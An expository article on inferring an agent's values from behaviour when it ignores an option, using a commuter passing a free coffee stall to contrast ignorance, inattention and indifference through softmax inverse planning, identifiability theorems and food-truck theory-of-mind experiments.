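# Telling ignorance, inattention and indifference apart when an agent ignores a relevant option

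## What do not knowing, not attending and not caring mean for an agent that plans?

An observer who wants to learn what an agent values usually has to infer it from the agent's actions. Either one may be a person or a program. Cognitive scientists, machine-learning researchers and economists have all built methods for doing this, but all of these methods have trouble when the agent ignores an option that looks worth having.

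A commuter who walks past a stall giving away coffee and takes none may be ignorant, inattentive or indifferent. An ignorant commuter does not know the coffee is free, because the stall opened this morning and looks like an ordinary one that charges. An inattentive commuter heard about the free coffee from a colleague yesterday, but planned this walk around two road crossings and a platform number without considering the coffee. An indifferent commuter thought about the coffee and did not want it enough to stop. The same explanations fit a mishap. A commuter who steps into a puddle may not have known it was there, may have seen it from across the road and then planned only around the traffic, or may have considered a wet shoe and not minded.

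Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, clipped dollar bills to a branch, bent it over a campus path at head height, and watched 396 people go by. Of those talking or texting on a phone, 6% stopped to look at the money or take it, compared with 20% of the rest. All but 12 people avoided the branch, but most left the money on it. The researchers treated stopping as the sign of awareness, so a student who saw the bills but didn't think them worth the bother counted as unaware. The gap between phone users and the rest suggests that inattention explains part of the result, since using a phone hardly makes a dollar less desirable, although it does make stopping more of a nuisance.

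### An agent that plans

To tell these explanations apart, we need a model of how beliefs and wants lead to actions. The standard one is the Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes it as the framework that economists and machine-learning researchers share when they infer preferences from behaviour. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the commuter is standing, how long until the train leaves, and whether the stall is open. An action takes the agent from one state to another, and the agent's beliefs about how the world works give the probability of each next state after each action. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent values more, with drawbacks such as a minute's delay counted as negative numbers.

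Planning means finding the actions with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. $Q(a)$ is that expected total when the agent takes action $a$ now and plans well afterwards.

A perfect planner takes the action with the highest $Q$ every time. People do not, and a model that predicts one action with certainty breaks down at the first commuter who does something else. Most researchers therefore use softmax choice, a rule under which the agent takes better options more often but not always:

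$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

The sum runs over all the available actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the agent comes closer to perfect planning. For example, if the coffee is worth 3 to the commuter, turning aside subtracts 1, and walking on is worth 0, then stopping has a $Q$ of 2. With $\beta = 1$, the commuter stops 88% of the time and walks on 12%. With $\beta = 3$, the commuter walks on about once in 400 mornings.

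The meaning of the randomness is less settled. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat it as noise in how agents carry out their plans. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the agent always takes the best action given everything it can see, and its choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the agent is considering. Both interpretations give the same formula, so an observer cannot use it to determine whether the commuter's choice on one of the 12% mornings was a slip or had an unseen reason.

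### Where each explanation sits

Ignorance sits in the beliefs. The commuter's picture of the street has no stall in it, or has one that charges four dollars, and the plan is a good plan for that street. Thinking harder would not have helped, because the information was not there to think about. (Never having conceived of such a stall is a different condition from thinking one unlikely, though either can leave the commuter without coffee.)

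An agent may also not know how rewarding an option is. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) stress that agents act on the costs and rewards they expect, which may not be the true ones. They found that four-year-olds already reason about others this way. The children watched two puppets each choose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children identified it as the one that had never seen the fruits before. Similarly, a commuter who has never tasted coffee can know all about the stall and still not know whether they would like the coffee.

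An inattentive agent leaves something relevant out of the representation it uses for a particular plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car on a grid. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and on ice the car slides left or right with probability 0.4. A driver who takes everything into account steers around the ice. Another driver plans with a simplified version of the road, called a construal, that leaves out the ice. This driver goes straight across and expects no slide, but the car can still slide. Both drivers have the same rewards, including the 100-point loss for hitting a parked car.

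Indifference comes from the reward function. The commuter knows about the stall, includes it and its free coffee in the plan, and has compared stopping with walking on, but values the coffee too little to make stopping worthwhile. If the coffee's value is 0.5 instead of 3 and the penalty for turning aside stays at 1, stopping has a net value of −0.5, and the commuter now walks on 62% of the time.

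Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning form of the problem, estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues point out that its standard version assumes the agent has an accurate and complete representation of the task. This assumption rules out ignorance and inattention, so whatever the agent ignores has to be explained by its rewards or treated as noise.

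### Working backwards from the action

Inverse planning is planning in reverse: the observer asks which beliefs and rewards would have led a planner to do what the agent did. Let $m$ stand for one complete hypothesis about the agent's mind, covering its beliefs, the representation it planned with and its reward function. There are two ways to write the probability that $m$ is true and the agent does $a$. One is $P(m \mid a)\,P(a)$ and the other is $P(a \mid m)\,P(m)$. Set them equal and divide by $P(a)$, and the result is Bayes' rule. Since $P(a)$ is the same for every hypothesis, an observer who only wants to compare hypotheses can drop it:

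$$P(m \mid a) \propto P(a \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the action. The softmax formula gives $P(a \mid m)$, and $P(m)$ is the prior, how plausible the hypothesis was before the agent acted. When the agent takes several steps, the observer multiplies the softmax probabilities of the steps.

The commuter who knows about the stall values the coffee at 3. Another commuter is equally keen but believes the corner is empty. This uninformed commuter expects to lose 1 and gain nothing by turning aside, so the probability of walking on is 73%, against 12% for the informed one. If the observer found the two equally plausible beforehand, a single walk past the stall makes ignorance about six times as likely as informed keenness. But if the observer had just watched the commuter read the sign, the prior for ignorance would be tiny, and ignorance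 would remain unlikely even after its odds rose sixfold.

An action shifts the posterior only when the hypotheses predict different actions. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. While the dot was on the shortest route to both goal A and goal B, people rated the two about equally likely. Once it had passed an obstacle and stepped towards one of them, the uncertainty disappeared. The inverse planning model's predictions matched people's ratings closely throughout.

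That model gave every agent a full view of the maze, so an agent's beliefs always matched its surroundings and ignorance could not arise. Later models dropped this assumption. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, modelled an observer who jointly infers what an agent saw, believed and wanted. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, computed a joint posterior over beliefs, preferences, biases and noise. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the softmax rule applies to the state the agent believes it is in, and the posterior covers the agent's goal together with its whole history of beliefs. All of these models can represent a commuter who does not know about the stall, but none separately represents one who knows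 about it and left it out of this morning's plan.

### Borders between the explanations

That missing slot matters because an agent can know a fact without using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a few of an adult's beliefs can be in the foreground of the mind at any moment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls those few occurrent beliefs and the rest standing beliefs. The commuter who heard about the coffee yesterday has a standing belief that never became occurrent on the way to the train.

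The philosophers Elga and Rayo describe the same gap as one of access, since stored information can be accessible for some purposes and not for others. A printed phone book makes it easy to look up a number by name, but it is close to useless for looking up a name by number. They argue that memory is similar. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who makes a move without realizing that it allows an easy checkmate. The player knows the rules and can see the board, and Schwarz calls the problem one "of access, not ignorance".

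Perception makes this distinction harder to draw. The students who ducked under the money had the bills in front of their eyes, but it is unclear whether they had the information. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish several failures, including not seeing a thing, seeing it without noticing it, and seeing it and then forgetting it. They also found that people who deny having seen anything unusual can still say better than chance which side it was on or what colour it was, so they had taken in some of the information.

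A workable rule is to ask whether the agent would have included the option in its plan if it had paid more attention, with the same things in view and in memory. If so, as with the bills on the branch, the case is inattention. If the stall was round a corner and nobody had mentioned it, no amount of attention would have revealed it, and the case is ignorance. Peripheral vision, where a person might make out only a smudge, doesn't fit neatly into either category.

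Indifference also covers two cases. Someone who considers an option and turns it down may dislike it, or may like it but find it too costly. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues define the value of a plan as its reward minus its cost, and they tested whether five-year-olds distinguish the two. The children saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The puppet chose each snack once, so a child who only counted choices would have found no preference. The children said that the puppet preferred crackers, because it chose them when the costs were equal.

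The commuter who likes coffee but will not queue four minutes for it is in the same position as the puppet. This commuter considered the stall when planning and rejected it because the wait outweighed the coffee, so the case counts as indifference, broadly understood. But the observer should not conclude that coffee is worth nothing to this commuter, who would happily accept a cup on the platform. A commuter who dislikes coffee would refuse it there. In the reward function, coffee has a positive value for the first commuter and a negative value for the second, but the total for stopping is negative for both.

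### Other explanations

Ignorance, inattention and indifference do not explain every missed option. A commuter can know about the coffee, have it in mind, want it and still not get a cup.

The simplest alternative explanation is a random slip. Someone may step in a puddle despite knowing about it, planning around it and hating wet shoes. Softmax choice allows for such slips, perhaps too easily, since a low enough $\beta$ will accommodate almost any behaviour. But an agent with a low $\beta$ should be erratic in everything else as well. Evans and colleagues warn against treating a systematic failing as random error. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

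Evans and colleagues model temptation, as in the smoker's case, with hyperbolic discounting, under which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. A commuter who discounts this way plans to stop for the free coffee but gives in to a bakery two doors before it.

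In their experiments, the agent walks towards a vegetarian cafe but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way, although another donut shop was closer to its starting point. When people knew that the agent was fully informed and had seen it choose the cafe before, they rated temptation as the best explanation. A separate group of 31 people saw much the same walk without that background and wrote their own explanations. False belief ("He did not know there was a closer location") and a liking for the shop where it ate were both more common than temptation. So ignorance, preference and temptation can all explain the same short walk, and which explanation people choose depends heavily on what they already know about the agent.

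The last rival explanation is a hidden drawback that the agent takes into account and the observer does not see. Perhaps the commuter owes the stallholder money. The drawback may also be imaginary. Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, had someone offer strangers a cookie left over from a meal. Of the people offered only the cookie, 39.4% ate it, compared with 20.5% of those also offered two dollars to eat it. The researchers did not ask the cookie group for reasons, but in a companion study with an imagined ice cream and a payment of $100, people commonly wrote that something might be wrong with the ice cream, such as dirt, poison or drugs.

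Free coffee from a stranger and dollar bills on a tree can also make people suspect a catch, so some of the students on that path may have seen the money and kept walking for that reason. An observer who attributed the refusals in the paid cookie group to a dislike of cookies would infer the wrong reward function, because the cookies were the same in both groups and only the offer differed.

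## What does each explanation imply about the agent's values, and why can one ignored option not decide between them?

An observer who sees a commuter walk past free coffee may want to use that observation to decide whether to bring her a cup tomorrow. To do so, the observer needs to estimate how much she values coffee, and the estimate depends on whether she walked past out of ignorance, inattention or indifference.

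### What each explanation does to the estimate

If a commuter doesn't know about a coffee shop, walking past it shouldn't change our estimate of how much she likes coffee, because she would walk past either way. Similarly, in the model built by Evans and colleagues, when the agent does not believe that a noodle shop is open, its route is equally plausible whether or not it likes noodles.

This holds only if knowing about the stall is unrelated to liking coffee. People who like coffee may look out for new stalls and have friends who mention them. If so, not knowing about the stall is weak evidence of not liking coffee.

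Indifference lowers the estimate of how much the agent values the option, but it only gives an upper limit. A commuter who considered the coffee stall, and who reliably takes the better option, must value the coffee less than she values avoiding the detour, though she may still like it.

With inattention, the stall is missing from the plan, so the walk is as uninformative as it is under ignorance. But the fact that she left the stall out may itself be informative. If $v$ is the value of the coffee to her, and she always walks on when the stall is not in her plan, then

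$$P(v \mid \text{inattentive, walks on}) \propto P(\text{inattentive} \mid v)\,P(v)$$

If she is equally likely to leave out the stall whatever the coffee is worth to her, the first factor is the same for every $v$ and the observer's estimate stays the same. If instead she leaves it out 10% of the time when she values coffee and 30% of the time when she doesn't, inattention alone lowers the observer's probability that she values coffee from 50% to 25%.

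*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) describes the same kind of dependence in online shopping. A recommender system uses information about a customer's preferences to pick which products to show, so the options already reflect those preferences. Models that don't account for this give biased estimates of what people like, and the effect appears in widely used datasets.

### When the agent walks into something

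When an agent ignores an obstacle, "she didn't care" means that she tolerates harm. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross a road. An observer who naively assumes the person has the bike lane in mind might think the person is trying to get hit.

Suppose that stepping back onto the pavement carries a penalty of 0.5 and that staying in the lane carries a one-in-ten chance of a collision. Someone who weighed this up and stayed must assign a collision a penalty below 5, making it less bad than ten steps back. If stepping back carries no penalty, only a reward function that gives the collision zero or positive reward can explain the choice without appealing to noise. But someone who did not know about the lane, or who was planning only around the cars, may dread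 a collision as much as anyone.

An assistant that wrongly concludes that the commuter dislikes coffee leaves her without a drink, but the same kind of mistake matters more in driving. Rane and colleagues describe a driver who starts to change lanes without seeing a car in the blind spot. An automatic braking system that concluded that the driver wanted to ram the other car would have no reason to brake.

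They also give a formula for how badly an observer can go wrong by assuming that the agent planned with the true workings of the task, $T$, when it really planned with a simplified version, $\tilde{T}$. One learner allows for the simplification and another does not. On the real task, their performance differs by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde{T}(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

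Here $\gamma$ is the factor, below one, by which the agent discounts each later step, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The last term is the mismatch between the two versions of the task at the point where they differ most. It runs from 0, when they agree everywhere, to 2, when they predict entirely different results for some action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the ceiling is 90 times the mismatch. The best and worst behaviour in such a task differ by at most 20, so the formula guarantees nothing once the mismatch passes 0.22. An agent that mistakes an open doorway for a wall is well past that threshold, with a mismatch of 2.

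### The coffee stall in numbers

Suppose the coffee is worth either 2 or 0 to the commuter, and the observer initially considers both values equally likely. Turning aside subtracts 0.5 from that value, walking on is worth 0, and the softmax parameter $\beta$ is 2. There is a 0.7 chance that she knows about the free coffee and, if she knows, a 0.8 chance that she includes the stall in this morning's plan. The observer treats both chances as independent of her taste for coffee.

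If she considers the stall and values the coffee, stopping is worth 1.5, and she walks on with probability $1/(1+e^{3}) = 0.047$. If she considers the stall but the coffee is worth nothing to her, stopping is worth −0.5, and she walks on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If the stall is not in her plan, she always walks on because she has no reason to turn aside.

The chance that she considers the stall is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, which leaves 0.44 for ignorance and inattention together. So

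$$P(\text{walks on} \mid \text{values coffee}) = 0.44 + 0.56 \times 0.047 = 0.467$$

$$P(\text{walks on} \mid \text{does not}) = 0.44 + 0.56 \times 0.731 = 0.849$$

Since the odds were even, the probability that she values coffee is now $0.467/(0.467+0.849)$, or about 0.35, down from 0.50. An observer who assumes that she knew about the stall and was attending to it drops the 0.44 from both lines and gets $0.047/(0.047+0.731)$, or about 0.06. This second observer is nearly certain she doesn't want coffee, even though both observers watched the same walk and used the same softmax rule.

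| Explanation | Probability before the walk | Chance of walking on | Probability after the walk | Chance that she values coffee, given this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Inattention | 0.14 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Considered and unwanted | 0.28 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Considered and wanted, but a slip | 0.28 | 0.047 | 0.02 | 1 |

The walk mainly lowers the probability that she considered the coffee and wanted it, from 0.28 to 0.02. The probability of indifference rises slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. Ignorance and inattention both predict the walk with certainty, so ignorance remains a little more than twice as likely as inattention. Ignorance is the most likely single explanation, but its probability is below one half, and it leads because of the observer's starting assumptions.

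The estimate of 0.35 depends on those assumptions too. If the observer had put the probabilities of knowing and attending both at 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.16. It changes less if we drop the assumption that a commuter without the stall in her plan never turns aside. If she sometimes turns down the side street for no reason, as softmax choice would allow, the estimate is 0.32.

### Five mornings in a row

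Watching for longer may help less than expected, because a commuter who doesn't know about the stall on Monday probably still doesn't know on Friday. Suppose her knowledge stays the same all week while her attention varies from morning to morning.

If she knows about the stall and values coffee, she walks on each morning with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.047 = 0.238$, and the chance of five passes in a row is 0.0008. If she knows and the coffee is worth nothing to her, the daily figure is 0.785 and the chance of five in a row is 0.298. If she is ignorant, five in a row are certain. The probability that she values coffee is then

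$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.0008}{(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.0008) + (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.298)} \approx 0.37$$

After five passes, the observer is slightly less sure that the commuter doesn't want coffee than after one. The estimated probability that she wants it dips to 0.32 after the second pass, then climbs to 0.45 after ten. This happens because, under softmax choice with these numbers, even an indifferent commuter stops on about a quarter of the mornings when she considers the stall. A long run of passes is therefore evidence against indifference too, and probability shifts to ignorance, which reaches 0.74 by the fifth morning.

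If she chose more reliably, the figures would change but the problem would remain. If she never slips, and so never stops for coffee she doesn't want, the estimate settles at 0.23 and stays there no matter how many mornings the observer watches. If her inattention also persists, because she plans the same walk the same way every day, the original softmax numbers give 0.44 after five passes.

Observers who overlook this persistence become far too confident that she doesn't value coffee. An observer who treats her knowledge as a fresh draw each morning, as if she might forget about the stall overnight and hear of it again, puts the probability that she values coffee at 0.05. An observer who assumes she always knows about the stall and pays attention to it puts the probability at about one in 870,000.

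### Low value or low attention

The general question is identifiability, or whether any amount of a given kind of data could tell two explanations apart. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from these demonstrations whether the distance to the laptop is unimportant or the person had too much else to think about.

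Their model makes the difficulty easy to see. The probability of a demonstration $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures some feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person values that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the person attends to it. Value and attention enter only as a product. A value of 4 with attention of 0.5 predicts exactly the same demonstrations as a value of 2 with attention of 1, and if either number is zero the other could be anything. A thousand more demonstrations given in the same way would pin down the product without splitting it. Merker and colleagues note that current methods treat inconsistent behaviour as evidence of a low value.

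Beliefs raise a similar problem. In a task with 10 states and 2 actions, knowing the agent's behaviour completely means knowing 10 numbers, the probability of one of the actions in each state. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers for the agent's rewards, beliefs and discounting together, so many combinations of beliefs and rewards will fit the behaviour perfectly.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate rewards from planning flaws

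Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They assume the observer already knows the agent's full policy, meaning what the agent does in every possible situation, so further watching would add nothing. The observer has to split this policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and contains all of the agent's biases, blind spots and false beliefs.

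Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. So the commuter could value coffee above everything else and have a planner that takes her past every stall without stopping.

This planner looks contrived, but preferring simpler explanations would not rule out every absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any correct explanation, running the planner on the reward function gives back the policy, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Several absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that. In one, the agent values nothing and its planner outputs the policy. In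 another, the agent earns a point for whatever it happens to do in each situation, and its planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. On this second account, the commuter walks past the stall because she values walking past stalls.

They argue that a believable explanation has to be much longer because it must describe human biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs would therefore favour the absurd explanations.

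Preferring simpler explanations does not even tell us whether the rewards are positive or negative. We can reverse all the rewards in any explanation and replace the planner with one that treats each set of rewards as the original would treat its reverse. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. The explanation that an agent likes coffee and skilfully seeks it is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it hates coffee and skilfully pursues what it hates.

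Some of these claims are better established than others. The first theorem is certain and almost trivial. The results about simplicity hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but someone could design a language in which the true explanation is one character long. The claim that the believable explanation is much more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

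Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a strong hand, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each leads Alice to call when paired with the corresponding belief.

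*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two explanations make the same predictions everywhere, new data never change their relative probability. Either explanation is enough for someone who only wants to predict what Alice will do, but someone who wants to help her needs to know which is true.

### Assumptions that make inference possible again

The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how the agent plans. The observer at the coffee stall, by contrast, assumed a softmax rule with a known $\beta$, a 0.7 chance of knowing and a 0.8 chance of attending. That observer remained unsure because one walk past a stall is weak evidence. Under the same assumptions, watching the agent choose after someone has pointed out the free coffee would be much stronger evidence.

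Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope of solving the problem. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. An observing program could start from similar assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) test some candidate assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assume that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because an agent that consistently pursues the opposite of its rewards would also satisfy it. So they also assume either that the agent is close to optimal, or that the observer already knows its rewards in some of the tasks and can learn from those how it plans. For the commuter, catching the train could be the task with known rewards.

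In simulated navigation tasks, learning how the agent planned gave better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was small compared with the errors from using a neural network to imitate a planner. Those errors reflect the tools available in 2019 and aren't evidence against the assumptions.

One way economists narrow the possibilities, described by Rawat and Rust, is to assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This makes rewards easier to estimate, but only by ruling out ignorance from the start, so it doesn't help an observer who suspects that the commuter hasn't heard about the stall. Another way is to assume what the agent wants and infer its beliefs. In a study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and used the choice of where to serve to infer what the server believed about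 the chances. Observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can also identify its rewards up to a constant, but the observer needs to know what the agent believes in each environment.

Any such assumption also has to be close to the truth. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out mathematically when an observer with a slightly wrong model of behaviour will still infer nearly the right rewards. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order, so differences that never affect a decision don't matter. Even by this standard, very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. Their worst-case criterion requires the observer to be nearly right for every reward function the agent might have, so a particular observer may do much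 better, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Assuming the wrong set of options

The observer at the stall can make this kind of error just by misjudging which options the commuter was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) begins with a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and never notices a cheaper one with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

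They label each such error with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could have chosen the best option and B if not. The number is 1 if the robot's assumed set of options is too small, 2 if it is too large, and 3 if it is wrong in both directions. To compare the classes, they simulated people choosing routes through four grids containing lava and a goal, and had a robot infer the rewards from each choice. Regret measures how much worse the robot then performed than one that knew the correct set of options.

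| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options, including the best one | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Adds the best option and leaves out some of the person's | 2.059 |

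When the best option was available to the person, errors about the rest of the set did little harm on average. The effects cancel exactly for A1 and A2, because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns an example of one class into an example of the other without changing the person's choice. The robot's loss in one case therefore equals its gain in the other.

The serious errors came when the robot wrongly assumed the person had a better option. The peanut shopper belongs to B2, as does a coffee-loving commuter who doesn't know about the stall. Average regret was about nine times higher in B3, though the median was zero in every class. A few very bad runs produced most of the B3 average, and the worst of the 24 runs, with a regret of 24.7, accounted for about half of it.

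The disasters happened when the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other bad route and included several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long walks. In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person considered, so if the person had at least two options, the set contains something worse than the one they picked. This isn't guaranteed for a commuter who considers only walking on. If she loves coffee, walking on is the worst choice in the observer's set, and the observer shifts towards believing that she dislikes coffee.

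A realistic bias can have the same effect. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because "goal" suggests a place to finish. The person therefore missed a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed the person had considered this route and rejected it, and that one mistake produced a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options, since this makes the serious B3 errors less likely. *I Know What You Meant* gives the opposite advice and proves that the worst case is better when the robot underestimates what a person could have done. The recommendations differ partly because Freedman and colleagues looked at averages over randomly generated sets, which they concede are not realistic. For an ignored option, assuming a large set means treating every omission as a refusal,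 which is how the observer at the stall gets to 0.06. An observer who assumes a small set leaves the stall out and stays at 0.50. This is safer, but the observer learns nothing from a commuter who did turn the coffee down. The estimate of 0.35 comes from giving each possible set a probability, and it is only as good as the observer's figures for how often people know about such a stall and think of it.

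## How do models detect that an agent did not know?

The observer at the coffee stall had to guess how likely the commuter was to know about the free coffee. An observer who can see the whole street has more evidence. If the stall is round a corner that the commuter never passes, she has had no chance to see it. If she goes to the corner, looks round it and comes back, she must have thought there might be something worthwhile there.

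Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled this kind of reasoning and compared the model with people's judgements. In 2017, Baker and colleagues analysed the model more fully and ran a new experiment.

### The food trucks

In both papers, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch on a small campus, drawn as a grid seen from above. Three food trucks serve it, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. The campus has only two parking spots, in opposite corners, and one may be empty. A building blocks the student's path and his view, so from the office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot but not what is in the far one.

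A man walks past a Korean food truck and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. There was no Mexican truck on campus that day, but people who watched him judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

To reach the same answer with a model, the researchers simulated the student. At each step he sees in every direction, except where the building blocks his view. He starts with a probability for each possible arrangement of trucks and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when he sees something new. He then uses the updated probabilities to plan. Each truck has its own reward, each step subtracts 1 from his total, and he picks his next move by softmax choice.

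The observer works back through the whole chain. For a single step, the calculation is

$$P(b_0, b_1, r, o, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, r)\,P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\,P(o \mid s)\,P(b_0, r, s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, including where the trucks are, and $o$ is what the student sees. His beliefs are $b_0$ before he sees $o$ and $b_1$ afterwards, $r$ is his reward function, and $a$ is the step he takes. From right to left, the factors are the prior, the probability of seeing $o$ in that situation, the probability that seeing $o$ moves his beliefs from $b_0$ to $b_1$, and the softmax probability of the step. Because the calculation covers beliefs and rewards together, a conclusion about one changes the conclusion about the other.

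A small example shows how they trade off. Suppose the far spot is three steps beyond the Korean truck, and the student would rather eat Korean food than Lebanese. If he stops at the Korean truck he gets its reward, $r_K$. If he walks on and finds the Mexican truck he gets $r_M - 3$, and if he doesn't find it he walks back and gets $r_K - 6$. When he gives the Mexican truck a probability $p$ of being there, walking on is better if

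$$p\,(r_M - r_K + 3) > 6$$

If he prefers Mexican food by 9 points, the walk is worthwhile only if he thinks the truck is more likely than not to be there. If he prefers it by 27 points, a probability just over 0.2 is enough. So the walk round the building shows that he preferred Mexican food and thought the truck might be there, but it doesn't show whether he had a mild preference and thought the truck was probably there, or a strong preference and thought it probably wasn't.

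### How well the model matched people

The researchers showed 78 animations to 17 people from a university subject pool, and excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. The animations varied the shape of the building, the starting point, the route and whether the far spot held a truck. Shading marked the area the student could not see. People used seven-point scales to rate how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had believed, before setting off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

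The first experiment in the 2017 paper seems to be a reanalysis of these same ratings rather than a replication, since the paper describes the same number of animations and the same mix of participants. The 2011 analysis used the 54 animations that showed a complete walk, and found correlations between the model and people of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The 2017 analysis used 73, leaving out only those in which the student took a needlessly long route, and found nearly the same correlations.

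They also ran a new experiment in which 176 online participants saw the agent's path but not the food. Three carts, selling Afghani, Burmese and Colombian food, stood in three halls. Participants knew that the agent liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. They had to judge from the path which cart was in which hall. In one case, the agent could see into the north hall from the start, walked far enough to see into the west hall, then returned to eat in the north. Most participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. If they were right, the agent walked away from its favourite food because the cart was closed, not because of ignorance or indifference.

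The researchers compared the model with three simpler ones to find out which parts of it mattered. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings.

| Model | What is different about it | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | The agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
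| MotionHeuristic | No beliefs or desires, only fitted links between movements and ratings | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief makes the same assumption as standard inverse reinforcement learning. It infers desires fairly well because people usually walk towards what they want, but it cannot explain a student who goes looking for a truck that isn't there. In 2011 the researchers had also tried a model in which the student has beliefs but never updates them. It reached 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, because it could explain a change of direction only by assuming that the student started with very odd beliefs.

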